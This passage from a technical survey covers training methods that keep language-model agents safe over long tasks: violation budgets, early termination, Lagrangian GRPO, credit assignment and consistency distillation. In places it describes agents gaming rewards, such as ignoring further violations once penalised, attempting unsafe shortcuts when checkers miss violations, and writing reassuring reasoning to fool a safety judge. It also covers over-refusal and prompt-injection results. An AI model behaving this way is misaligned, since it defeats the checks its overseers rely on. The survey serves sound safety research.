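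The fixed penalty creates two more bad incentives. An agent that has exhausted its budget incurs a penalty of n per step whether or not it commits further violations, so it has no reason to avoid them. And in a 400-step run, an agent that exhausts its budget at step 10 incurs the penalty for 390 more steps, while one that exhausts it at step 390 incurs it for only 10. Without a separate penalty for the violation, the late one leads to a much smaller total penalty.

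Moghimi and Ávila Pires also give the agent a running record, but they penalise the amount by which the total cost exceeds the budget, so each further violation adds to the penalty. Their agent outperformed every baseline on all 16 simulated navigation tasks. In one of them, it exceeded its budget by less than a version that constrained only the expected cost. Violations within the budget still add no penalty, so the budget for a severe hazard should be zero.

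For a language-model agent, a checking program could keep the record as a line in the context and update it after each tool call. The record is only as accurate as the check, though. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) warns that adding a constraint's state to an agent's observations is not enough when some tool calls go unlogged.

### Ending the run at the first violation

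Ending the run at a violation prevents the agent from earning further reward. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that the best policy under this rule is also the best policy for the original constrained problem if the reward on termination is low enough.

That condition matters when each step is penalised. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per step and an agent with 200 steps left expects to fail anyway. Continuing would add 10 in penalties, so a violation that ends the run for a penalty of 5 is the better choice. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that collided in 100% of runs during preliminary training, when collisions ended the episode. This may have happened because the reward penalised the arm for every step and for its distance from the goal. The researchers switched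 to penalising collisions without ending the run.

Training can also put too much weight on avoiding interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an episode ended whenever an expert stopped the agent. Even with no penalty for being stopped, the agent learned to avoid it above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Counting the estimated value of what would have followed the stop fixed this.

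If each step earns a positive reward, ending the run when a violation occurs penalises late violations least. A violation at step 10 of 400 forfeits the rewards of 390 steps, while one at step 395 forfeits the rewards of only five. Ending runs early also gives the agent less practice. Sun, Xu and colleagues found that agents trained this way visit a much narrower range of states, and in a long task the missing states would include many of the late ones.

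A related method continues the run after a violation but stops counting safety costs. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) sets the safety discount to zero at any violating state, which reduces overestimates of future cost. The estimate is therefore the same whether or not more violations follow the first.

### Zero reward for any violation

A developer can also multiply the task score by a safety score that is 1 if the run contains no violation and 0 otherwise. A violation at step 400 then removes as much reward as one at step 1. An agent gains little or nothing by stopping early to avoid risk, because an unfinished task scores low or zero.

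After the first violation, however, the reward is zero whatever the agent does next, so the agent has no reason to limit the damage, report the problem or avoid a second violation. Abandoning the task safely also earns zero. An agent that sees no safe way to finish therefore loses nothing by trying an unsafe one, and gains if the checker sometimes misses violations.

Giving safe failure a small reward would fix part of this. If safe success scores 1, safe failure 0.2 and any violation 0, an agent should attempt a risky step only if its chance of safe success is above 20%. The developer can raise that threshold for more severe hazards, but the agent will then abandon more tasks. Subtracting a little more for each further violation would also give the agent a reason to stop after the first.

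### Lagrangian GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way to combine the Lagrangian method with GRPO distorts the balance between reward and cost. This approach subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and then normalises the result within the group, so changing λ also changes the standard deviation that divides both terms.

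The distortion can weaken the influence of rare costs. If 8 of 16 rollouts complete the task and one commits a violation, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the reward and about 0.24 for the cost. Relative to the reward, the cost has about half the influence it would have if both were on the same scale. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise reward and cost separately before combining them. The result no longer matches the original Lagrangian objective exactly, as they acknowledge, but training was more stable in a grid world, a driving simulation and a set of mathematics problems. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents in simulated clinical tasks.

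*SafeDojo* (2026) uses it to train robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy proposes 16 trajectories for the same situation, and a video model predicts what each would look like. One classifier scores task success in the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. With r̂ᵢ and ĉᵢ as the separately normalised reward and cost of trajectory i, its advantage is

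Aᵢ = r̂ᵢ − ηĉᵢ,

where η plays the role of λ. After each group, the method updates η by

η ← max(0, η + 0.05(c̄ − 0.2)),

where c̄ is the group's mean cost before normalisation and 0.2 is the budget.

*SafeDojo* defines its constraint with a discounted sum of costs but trains on the average of each trajectory's 16 riskiest steps. The average doesn't depend on when the risk occurs, so a late collision counts as much as an early one. But it dilutes brief violations. A trajectory with three steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. That may be acceptable for a robot arm whose collisions last many steps, but the average would be a poor measure for an agent that can delete a database in one step.

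On tasks with obstacles near the target, the trained policy finished without a collision in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative and 39.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. With obstacles placed in new positions, the trained policy scored 49.6% and the best alternative 49.5%. In the suite with the longest tasks, which averaged about 470 steps, *SafeDojo* scored 34.0% with obstacles near the target, the same as the model before reinforcement learning.

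Adapting the multiplier η during training may have contributed little. In tests on one task, holding η fixed lowered the safe success rate only from 48% to 46% and raised overall task success from 60% to 68%. The starting value mattered more, with safe success at 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time for η to move away from a poor starting value.

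Violations by language-model agents can also be too rare to measure in each update. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a batch of 64 runs has a 53% chance of containing none, and λ then falls even if the limit is far below 1%. Starting rollouts just before known hazards produces more violations to learn from. But the violation rate from those starting points is much higher than in complete runs, so the developer must set the limit accordingly.

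### A joint reward for computer-use agents

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the product of task and safety scores for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their reward is

r = r_c · r_s,

where r_c is task completion, from 0 to 1, and r_s is 1 only if the agent triggers no hazard at any step. A program checks for the hazard after every action, so an agent cannot earn the reward by triggering it and then restoring the earlier state.

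The researchers created ordinary computer tasks and added hazards such as deceptive pop-ups and phishing pages, leaving a safe way to finish. They kept 460 trajectories in which an agent recognised the hazard and completed the task safely. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-9B on these trajectories, along with 2,199 successful ones without added hazards and 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or had no safe solution. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, but only on tasks without added hazards. The joint reward was therefore used to choose fine-tuning examples, and the study doesn't show what happens when an agent learns from that reward by trial and error.

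The table gives results in percent. OSWorld measures success at ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND gives harmless-looking instructions in situations where carrying them out can cause harm, and its column shows how often the agent avoided the harmful outcome.

| Training | OSWorld | OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and safe completions | 53.2 | 13.0 |
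| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| All three kinds | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 64.3 |

The 81 refusals account for most of the safety gain. Adding them to the other two kinds of example raised avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3%. The safe completions, the examples that meet the joint standard, mainly helped preserve useful work. Replacing them with more refusals lowered OSWorld success by 6.5 points and hardly changed avoidance.

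OS-BLIND counts an agent as avoiding harm if it either refuses or fails, so some of the gain may come from over-refusal. Success on OSWorld stayed high, so the agent doesn't refuse tasks in general, but it may still be too cautious in situations that look risky.

In Kang and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks reduced avoidance by only two points. Training on task reward alone harmed safety far more in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. Kang and colleagues had already taught their agent when to refuse, and their tasks may have offered fewer rewards for unsafe shortcuts.

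OSWorld runs stopped after 50 steps, and the agent worked from a shortened history. Phishing pages and fake login pages were open before the agent's first action. The product reward would treat a hazard at step 400 the same way as one present at the start, but these experiments did not train or test an agent on runs that long.

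## Assigning credit for a violation to the steps that caused it

A penalty that stays strong late in a run still has to apply to the right actions. An outcome check can show that a run contained a violation, but not which actions caused it.

### One violation among eight rollouts

Eight rollouts start from the same server-maintenance task. Seven finish safely and score 1. In the eighth, the agent needs to read one log file at step 200 but requests administrator access to the whole server. At step 300 it uses that access to delete another team's files, so the rollout scores 0. The group's mean is 0.875 and its standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33. The unsafe rollout therefore gets an advantage of about −2.65, and each safe one gets about +0.38.

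Basic GRPO applies the same −2.65 to the deletion and to each of the 299 steps before it. If the agent takes the same action in the same situation in all eight rollouts, the penalty for that action mostly cancels, as it does for a shared prefix. An action that appears only in the unsafe rollout keeps the full penalty, even if it was a harmless extra test. Over many groups, extra tests should also appear in safe rollouts and have their penalty offset, but that takes a lot of data when violations are rare.

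Cancellation can also preserve a bad habit. If the agent requests administrator access in all eight rollouts and misuses it in only one, the credits for the request sum to zero, so training doesn't make the agent less likely to request it.

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng et al., 2025) describes misplaced blame in models that solve mathematics problems by running code over several turns. When the last turns fail, training also penalises sound work in the early ones, and the model drifts towards answering in a single turn. A safety penalty could similarly teach an agent to avoid long tasks.

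### How averaging over tokens changes the signal

Xue and colleagues use a common form of GRPO that averages over each rollout's own tokens. Leaving out clipping, it maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where G is the number of rollouts and Lᵢ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in rollout i. If every step has 100 tokens, the deletion at step 300 carries 1/300 of its rollout's weight. The same deletion at the end of a 10-step rollout would carry 1/10, or 30 times as much, although the harm is identical.

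Some developers instead average over all the tokens in the batch. If the seven safe rollouts last only 100 steps each, this raises the deletion's weight from 1/2,400 to 1/1,000, but it raises the weight of the 299 earlier steps just as much. The unsafe rollout now accounts for 30% of the tokens, so the batch's negative credit totals 0.79 and its positive credit totals 0.26. Averaging within each rollout would have made both totals 0.33.

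*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measured this effect in agents that use code to solve mathematics problems. Averaging over all tokens turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches, because longer runs tended to have more negative credit. As training went on, a smaller share of the agents' tool calls ran successfully, and their accuracy eventually dropped below that of a model trained without tools.

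### Advantage estimation over long rollouts

Another approach is to estimate how much each action changed the agent's prospects. A value function V(s) predicts the reward the agent can expect from situation s. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, usually trains a second model, the critic, to make this prediction. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe the standard way to use it, generalized advantage estimation:

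δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ measures how much better or worse events turned out than the critic predicted. The discount factor γ is usually 1 in language-model training, and λ sets how quickly an action's credit gives less weight to later δs.

With λ at 0.95, a surprise 100 positions later keeps 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its weight. If the decay applies per token, 100 positions is one step of the example, so even step 299 receives very little of the direct penalty for the deletion. If the decay applies per step, the access request at step 200 receives about 0.6% of that penalty. Setting λ to 1 would remove the decay, but each action's credit would then include the random variation of everything that follows.

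A good critic can restore the penalty that the decay removes. Suppose it has learned that runs finish safely 90% of the time without administrator access but only 60% of the time with it. Its prediction then falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the agent requests access, so the request gets a penalty of 0.3 with no decay. If the critic instead predicted 0.9 until the deletion, the request would get a penalty of only about 0.005. The good critic also penalises the request in rollouts that end safely, where GRPO would reward it.

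The critic has to learn these predictions from the same distant rewards. Yuan and colleagues found that λ below 1 also weakens the critic's training signal, so its early predictions stay poor. They set λ to 1 for the critic and kept it at 0.95 for the agent's policy. They also trained the critic in advance on a fixed model's outputs, which were long chains of reasoning without tools. With these changes, a model's score on competition mathematics rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) also uses separate λ values for the critic and the policy. A safety critic has an added difficulty: if 1% of runs contain a violation, it can predict 0.99 everywhere and be nearly right.

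Predicting values only at the boundaries between steps may be easier than predicting them at every token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each complete response as one action. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) cites evidence that token-level value networks are unreliable. It argues that its method avoids this problem because it uses fewer than ten boundaries and the context changes a lot at each one. That argument may not apply to a 300-step run, which has far more boundaries, many of them between nearly identical situations.

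Step-level and token-level advantages can also be combined. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the step-level advantage to set the average credit for a response, and token-level advantages only to shift credit within it. In a preliminary comparison, this combination had higher success rates than either level alone on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The paper's experiments measured task success, not safety. *VETTA* sets both γ and λ to 0.95 per step, so direct credit falls below 1% after 45 steps, and assigning blame to earlier steps depends on the critic.

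### Rewards for runs, steps and comparisons

A reward for the whole trajectory requires only a judgment of whether a violation occurred anywhere, but even that is hard when no program can check it. *DriftNet* (2026) cites benchmark results in which frontier models reach an F1 score of only 76.7% when they label complete trajectories safe or unsafe. Both missed violations and false alarms lower the F1 score.

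Rewarding each step separately can penalize the deletion itself, provided each action is compared fairly with its alternatives. Gu and colleagues train their guard by comparing each response only with others sampled from the same prefix, subtracting the average score of the alternatives. Later events don't affect the comparison, so a correct decision at step 20 keeps its credit even if the guard misses a violation at step 300. They also give the steps that need intervention half of the total weight, because routine steps would otherwise dominate the update. An agent could be trained with the same kind of comparison, but someone would have to label the steps, and the developer would have to sample several actions at each chosen prefix.

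A third kind of reward comes from a judge that ranks trajectories. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge in MOSAIC, which trains agents to plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then act or refuse. The agent generates four trajectories for each task. The judge, a language model, compares every pair and chooses the safer and more appropriate trajectory, or declares a tie. Each trajectory's reward is its number of wins, with ties counting half, plus smaller adjustments for format and length.

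If one trajectory refuses a harmful request at once, another opens a sensitive page before refusing, and two carry out the request and tie for last, their wins are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. A reward based only on whether the agent completed the harm would score both refusals the same. MOSAIC can therefore teach an agent to refuse early rather than abandon the task late, but it still gives each trajectory a single advantage, which applies to all its steps.

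The table shows results before and after training. All figures are percentages except the harm score, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The first three rows come from AgentHarm and the rest from Agent Security Bench, which tests resistance to malicious instructions.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 18 → 9 | 9 → 8 | 6 → 9 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74 → 87 | 86 → 89 | 94 → 88 |
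| Benign tasks refused | 13 → 15 | 13 → 23 | 43 → 19 |
| Successful attacks through the user's prompt | 55 → 42 | 46 → 29 | 19 → 28 |
| Successful attacks through a tool result | 40 → 33 | 46 → 43 | 28 → 39 |
| Benign tasks completed | 90 → 84 | 44 → 85 | 78 → 91 |

Qwen2.5-7B became safer but completed less work. Qwen3-4B finished almost twice as many benign tasks on one benchmark but refused more benign tasks on the other. Phi-4 refused fewer benign tasks but became less safe on every measure in the table. This may be because the judge's instructions favour helpful completion in borderline cases and Phi-4 started out very cautious. Agarwal and colleagues present the differences as adaptation to each model, but a developer who started with a safe, cautious model would have lost some of that safety.

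They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that rated trajectories one at a time. That version refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the pairwise version, and followed more malicious instructions. However, the single-trajectory judge could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", while win counts provide several levels. A judge that scored single trajectories from 0 to 3 would be a fairer control. The comparison also provides little evidence about depth, because the malicious instructions arrived in the user's prompt or the first tool result.

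An agent that refuses at step 5 of a long task because something might go wrong at step 300 has failed to do the work. A judge should therefore measure how quickly the agent responds after the first visible sign of risk, rather than how early in the run it stops.

### Does more precise credit help?

Studies from 2026 reach different answers to this question, and all of them measured task success rather than safety.

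Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found that credit for individual tool calls helps agents search for information. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model measures how predictable the correct answer has become. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The next call earns

log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁).

A call that halves the remaining gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that leaves the gap unchanged gets zero. The total credit depends only on the start and end of the run, so extra searches can't inflate it. TRACE also gives each call some of the credit from the next few calls, because a search may help only once the agent opens a result. It then adds these credits to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

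On a search benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 36.4 with GRPO and 42.6 with TRACE. But giving the turn-level credit a large weight lowered the smaller model's score to 31.1, and looking too many calls ahead lowered it to 28.9. Each of these variations was tested in a single training run.

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained versions of a customer-service agent on the same batch of rollouts, varying only how they distributed the reward across steps. They then scored each version on new tasks by the share of required database changes it made correctly.

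| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2 |
| Success or failure, same credit for every step | 48.4 |
| Partial progress, same credit for every step | 56.3 |
| Partial progress, credit on the steps where progress appeared | 51.0 |
| Partial progress, credit on random steps | 51.3 |

Concentrating credit on the steps with visible progress did no better than concentrating it on random steps. The checker registered progress only when the agent changed the database, which happened at just one step in 98% of rollouts. Success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, most of which only looked up information and so received no credit. In a second experiment, with the total credit held fixed, putting all of it on one step did 4.8 points worse than spreading it over all steps. Spreading it over every tool call removed the deficit. Each comparison used only the first training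 update, so the ranking might change over a full training run.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* takes a narrower approach. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, the method raises all of those tokens' advantages until the average is zero. It also compares the rewards of runs with and without tools, and retrains the model on calls from successful runs. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The method would need to be changed for safety training, because the violating command is a tool call and the adjustment would reduce its penalty.

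These results can be reconciled because TRACE keeps the ordinary advantage on every step and adds local credit to it, while the concentrated versions in *Coverage, Not Targeting* take credit away from most steps. TRACE can also detect a useful search, which a database checker cannot. But Tao and colleagues did not report a version with the same turn-level credits shuffled among the steps, the control that *Coverage, Not Targeting* recommends. This leaves open the possibility that some of TRACE's gain could come from having more feedback rather than from assigning it to the right steps.

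Assigning credit precisely may matter more for safety than for task success. When an agent completes a task, it makes sense to reinforce every step because success required all of them. Preventing a violation may require changing only one step, so a penalty spread over 300 steps mostly discourages useful work. This reasoning still needs to be tested in an experiment that measures violations.

### When the cause lies before the violation

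In the server example, training should discourage both the access request and the deletion. Penalising only the deletion would leave the access request unchanged, just as training from a late prefix does. An agent penalised only for the request would still be willing to delete files whenever a task legitimately required such access.

Labelling rules differ on which step to flag in such a case. *HINTBench* (2026) instructs its judge to report escalation and expansion of scope as violations, which would flag step 200. *DreamGuard* (2026) labels the earliest action that would itself cause a concrete hazard, not one that merely looks unsafe, which points to step 300. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first step with enough evidence of a violation to explain why the run failed, and the request alone probably wouldn't qualify. A developer who trains on any of these labels also adopts the labelling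 rule's definition of what the agent did wrong.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) notes that many unsafe trajectories have several causes spread across the run, and its benchmark labels whole chains of causes. Even when annotators agree on one root cause, models have trouble finding it. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed trajectories with human labels. The best existing method found the exact step 13.2% of the time, and their own found it 24.1% of the time. At 24.1% accuracy, a penalty placed entirely on the chosen step would fall on the wrong step about three times in four. The benchmark covers failures of all kinds, so accuracy on safety violations could differ.

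A developer can test a suspected cause by experiment. Starting from step 200, the agent could continue 16 times with administrator access and 16 times with permission to read only the log. If six runs with full access end in a violation and none with limited access do, the request probably contributed. At 100 steps each, the 32 runs would take about 3,200 steps, so this is practical for only a few suspected steps per trajectory.

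### What a step-level judge must see

To judge the deletion, a model needs the user's request, the rules and permissions in force, the exact command, and enough history to know whose files it would delete. Gu and colleagues' guard receives the task, the access policy and the proposed action, but only a limited view of earlier records. If that view omits a rule from step 2, the guard can make the same mistake as the agent.

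*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check for violations that tool arguments, results or changes to the environment can establish directly, and uses a model to judge only the cases that need interpretation. The model's input is the request, the observable history, the tool arguments and a description of the task's risks, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The violation rate excludes runs that the judge can't resolve. Training should exclude them too, because counting them as safe would reward actions that are hard to interpret.

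MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's reasoning, which Agarwal and colleagues report improves training and helps the judge identify intent. But the agent may learn to write reassuring reasoning before an unsafe action. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) proposes testing safety judges before training by adding sentences that claim a response is safe. It also checks the trained model with a second judge, but warns that a similar judge may miss the same problems as the first.

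False alarms can also outnumber correct penalties. If each of the eight rollouts lasted 300 steps, the deletion would be one step out of 2,400. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe steps would raise about 24 false alarms, so only about 4% of its penalties would fall on the deletion. Using the judge only on the rollout that the outcome check marked unsafe would prevent false alarms in the other seven and raise that share to about 23%.

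Accuracy also varies with the hazard. *StepGuard* (2026), a guard that checks each action before it runs, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn by 77.3% while reducing useful work by 2.8%. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful, it had a worse balance between safety and useful work.

A judge given the whole run can recognise the access request as a mistake because its input includes what happened at step 300. It may also count a choice that was reasonable at the time as a mistake, such as opening a file that turned out to contain malicious instructions. To avoid this, a developer can use the full run to find suspicious steps, then use a judge given only the history up to each step to assess whether a safer action was available.

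## Training long-context responses to match short-context ones

Consistency training teaches an agent to behave the same way after a long history as it does after a short one. The training target is the agent's own behaviour after the short history, whereas rewards and step labels require a person, a program or another model to judge what the agent did.

### The objective

Let s be a short context and ℓ a long one that poses the same decision. A model π gives each possible response y a probability π(y | s) after the short context and π(y | ℓ) after the long one. Over many such pairs, training minimises

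E[ D( π(· | ℓ), π(· | s) ) ],

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a more general form, in which the two inputs can differ in any way the developer chooses. The objective needs no label for the right response, so any flaws in the short-context behaviour carry over too.

A model could also shrink the difference between its short-context and long-context responses by becoming as unsafe after short histories as it is after long ones. Many methods prevent this by using a frozen copy of the model for the short-context responses, so that only the long-context responses change.

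### When two contexts make a valid pair

A pair of short and long contexts is valid if the same action is right in both. The short context must therefore include everything in the long one that should affect the decision.

In the earlier example, the agent is allowed to modify a staging database but not production, and it reaches a cleanup command at step 180. The short context would keep the user's request, the permission given at step 2, the cleanup script's contents and the release checklist. It would leave out about 170 steps of queries and tests.

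Suppose that at step 90 the user had allowed changes to production. The short-context agent, which doesn't see that message, would still clean up only staging, so training would teach the agent to ignore an authorisation. It would be worse if the user had instead put staging off limits, because training would then teach the agent to ignore a new restriction. Tool results can matter in the same way, for example if a listing at step 70 shows that staging holds the only copy of a customer's file.

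Even material that looks irrelevant can affect an agent's decision. When Hadeliya and colleagues chose encyclopaedia text to pad agent tasks, they tried to avoid passages that would help the agent solve the task. They also worried that information about topics such as fraud could make the agent refuse more often. Starting from a short context and adding history known to be unrelated is probably easier than cutting down a long trajectory without losing anything important.

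The position of the added history matters too. *DIAL* (2026) trains models to follow an instruction, such as mentioning a given concept, to a chosen degree. Putting one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests reduced drift over a ten-turn conversation. But even with this training, a version of the model that received its instruction only in the first turn stopped mentioning the concept from turn 2 onward. So training that teaches an agent to keep following an early rule should put the extra history between the rule and the decision, as in the cleanup example.

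### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a supervised form of the method for a different problem. Language models tend to pick an answer that the user suggests and then write reasoning to justify it. The researchers sampled a model's response to a plain question, added a cue suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response to the altered question. For a short and a long context, the procedure is

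y ∼ π₀(· | s), then minimise −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | ℓ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π₀ is the model before training and π_θ is the model being trained. The loss is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and only the source of the target differs.

The cue pointed to a random answer, so it was sometimes right. The model thus had reason to ignore the cue rather than avoid whatever the user suggested.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs and 10,000 ordinary instructions. They trained a control model on its own responses to unaltered questions. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate at which the model gave the wrong answer the cue suggested. The second and fourth rows instead show how often the model changed its answer.

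| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and that of the other eight fell by 37% on average. When training used a single wording of the cue instead of several, the average reduction for the other eight was only 20%. Sensitivity to the order of options hardly changed, perhaps because that bias involves no added text for the model to learn to ignore. A long history is added text, but an agent can't simply ignore it, because it may contain the rule the agent must follow.

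These experiments measured resistance to misleading cues in short prompts, not agent safety. The procedure would apply to the cleanup example as follows.

1. The developer builds the short context described above, which has about six steps.
2. The current agent responds to it, and cleans up staging only.
3. The developer places that response after the full 179-step history.
4. Fine-tuning applies the loss only to the response.

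If the agent violates the rule in 1% of short contexts, about one target in 100 will show it deleting production data. A developer would want to check for those targets and drop them, even though the basic method doesn't require it.

Dai and colleagues also took their training targets from an easier context, but that context had a more obvious hazard as well as a shorter history, so their results don't isolate the effect of shortening the history.

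The responses should come from the model that is about to be trained. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared such responses with ones from an older, weaker model. Fine-tuning on the older model's responses gave worse results for all five models tested, except for a tie on one measure for the smallest.

### On-policy self-distillation

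Supervised targets contain only the safe responses that the short-context agent wrote. If the agent begins its reasoning after the long history with "The checklist names both databases, so I will run the command as written," no training example shows how to continue, because the short-context agent never wrote that sentence.

On-policy self-distillation fills this gap. The model reads the long context and generates a response, in the role of student. A copy of the model reads the short context, in the role of teacher. The teacher writes nothing, but computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's response. Training minimises

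E over y ∼ π_θ(· | ℓ) of Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | ℓ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where π_T is the teacher and KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. With the student's distribution in first place, this is called the reverse KL divergence. Forward KL puts the teacher first.

The student is now trained on the sentence it wrote, and the teacher, with the user's rule nearby in its context, may favour continuing with "but the user told me not to modify production." *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to older work on imitation. If a learner errs at a small rate ε in situations an expert would reach, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by order εT², because an early error leads to situations the learner has no examples of. Querying the expert in the situations the learner reaches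 slows this growth, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

A simple case shows why the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose the agent runs the unsafe command 1% of the time after the short history and 12% after the long one, close to GPT-5.5's rates in the GHOST experiments. Treat each command as a single choice. A common way to estimate the reverse-KL update weights each sampled choice by

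log( teacher's probability / student's probability ).

The unsafe command gets log(0.01/0.12), or about −2.5, and the safe one gets log(0.99/0.88), or about +0.12. The update therefore strongly discourages the unsafe command and only slightly reinforces the safe one. The reverse KL is about 0.19, compared with 0.09 for the forward KL. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL in safety training on the grounds that a safe model must avoid putting probability on forbidden behaviour but need not cover every response the teacher might give.

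Song and Zheng point out that scoring only the sampled tokens can suppress a bad token without showing what should replace it. If the student gives the safe alternative almost no probability, suppressing the bad token raises that probability only slightly. Comparing the student's and teacher's full distributions avoids this problem but takes more computation.

A few tokens may carry most of the useful training signal. In the cleanup example, the safe and unsafe commands are identical through the word "staging". The student then writes a comma, while the teacher would probably end the command. Liu and colleagues found about 80% of the distillation loss in about 8% of the tokens, though their teacher reads safety guidelines rather than a shorter history. They train only on tokens that affect safety, because the rest mostly reflect differences in style.

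In this setting, only the response is on-policy, because the student generates a new action after a recorded history that it didn't produce. For the whole trajectory to be on-policy, the student would have to work through the task itself, and the developer would need a matching short context for every hazard it reached.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from expert models as unstable on long agent trajectories, because the student's text drifts away from the teacher's training data. The model's developers first trained the student on expert trajectories, then excluded the later parts of drifting trajectories from the loss. Excluding those parts would suit safety training poorly, because the hazards are in the late steps.

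### Canonical-context distillation

Lin, Liu and colleagues' *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) applied on-policy self-distillation to conversations in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. In these conversations, a model often guesses an answer before it has all the facts, and the guess stays in the context. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of grade-school maths problems when it got the complete prompt, but 65.9% when the same information arrived over several turns. It solved 87.4% when all the pieces came in a single message, in the same order. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the conversation and the model's own replies in it, rather than from splitting up the problem.

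In canonical-context on-policy distillation (CCOPD), the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that reads the complete prompt. The student reads the conversation and writes the final answer. The loss is the reverse KL, averaged over the tokens of that answer. It excludes the earlier replies because the student doesn't have all the information in the teacher's prompt until the last turn. Matching the teacher on those replies would teach the student to guess at facts it hadn't been given.

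Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 pairs, all maths problems, and tested it on 103 other maths problems and five other kinds of task. The table compares CCOPD with other training methods. The scores for the five other kinds of task combine accuracy with measures of text quality.

| Training | Maths, complete prompt | Maths, several turns | Five other tasks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
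| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Self-distillation from a teacher with extra information | 86.0 | 56.2 | 39.9 |
| CCOPD with forward KL | 93.3 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| CCOPD | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

CCOPD raised the multi-turn maths score by 16.6 points and left the score on complete prompts unchanged. GRPO also helped with maths, but its gain did not transfer to the other tasks. Reverse KL scored 3.5 points higher than forward KL, but its advantage is less certain because that is a small difference on 103 problems.

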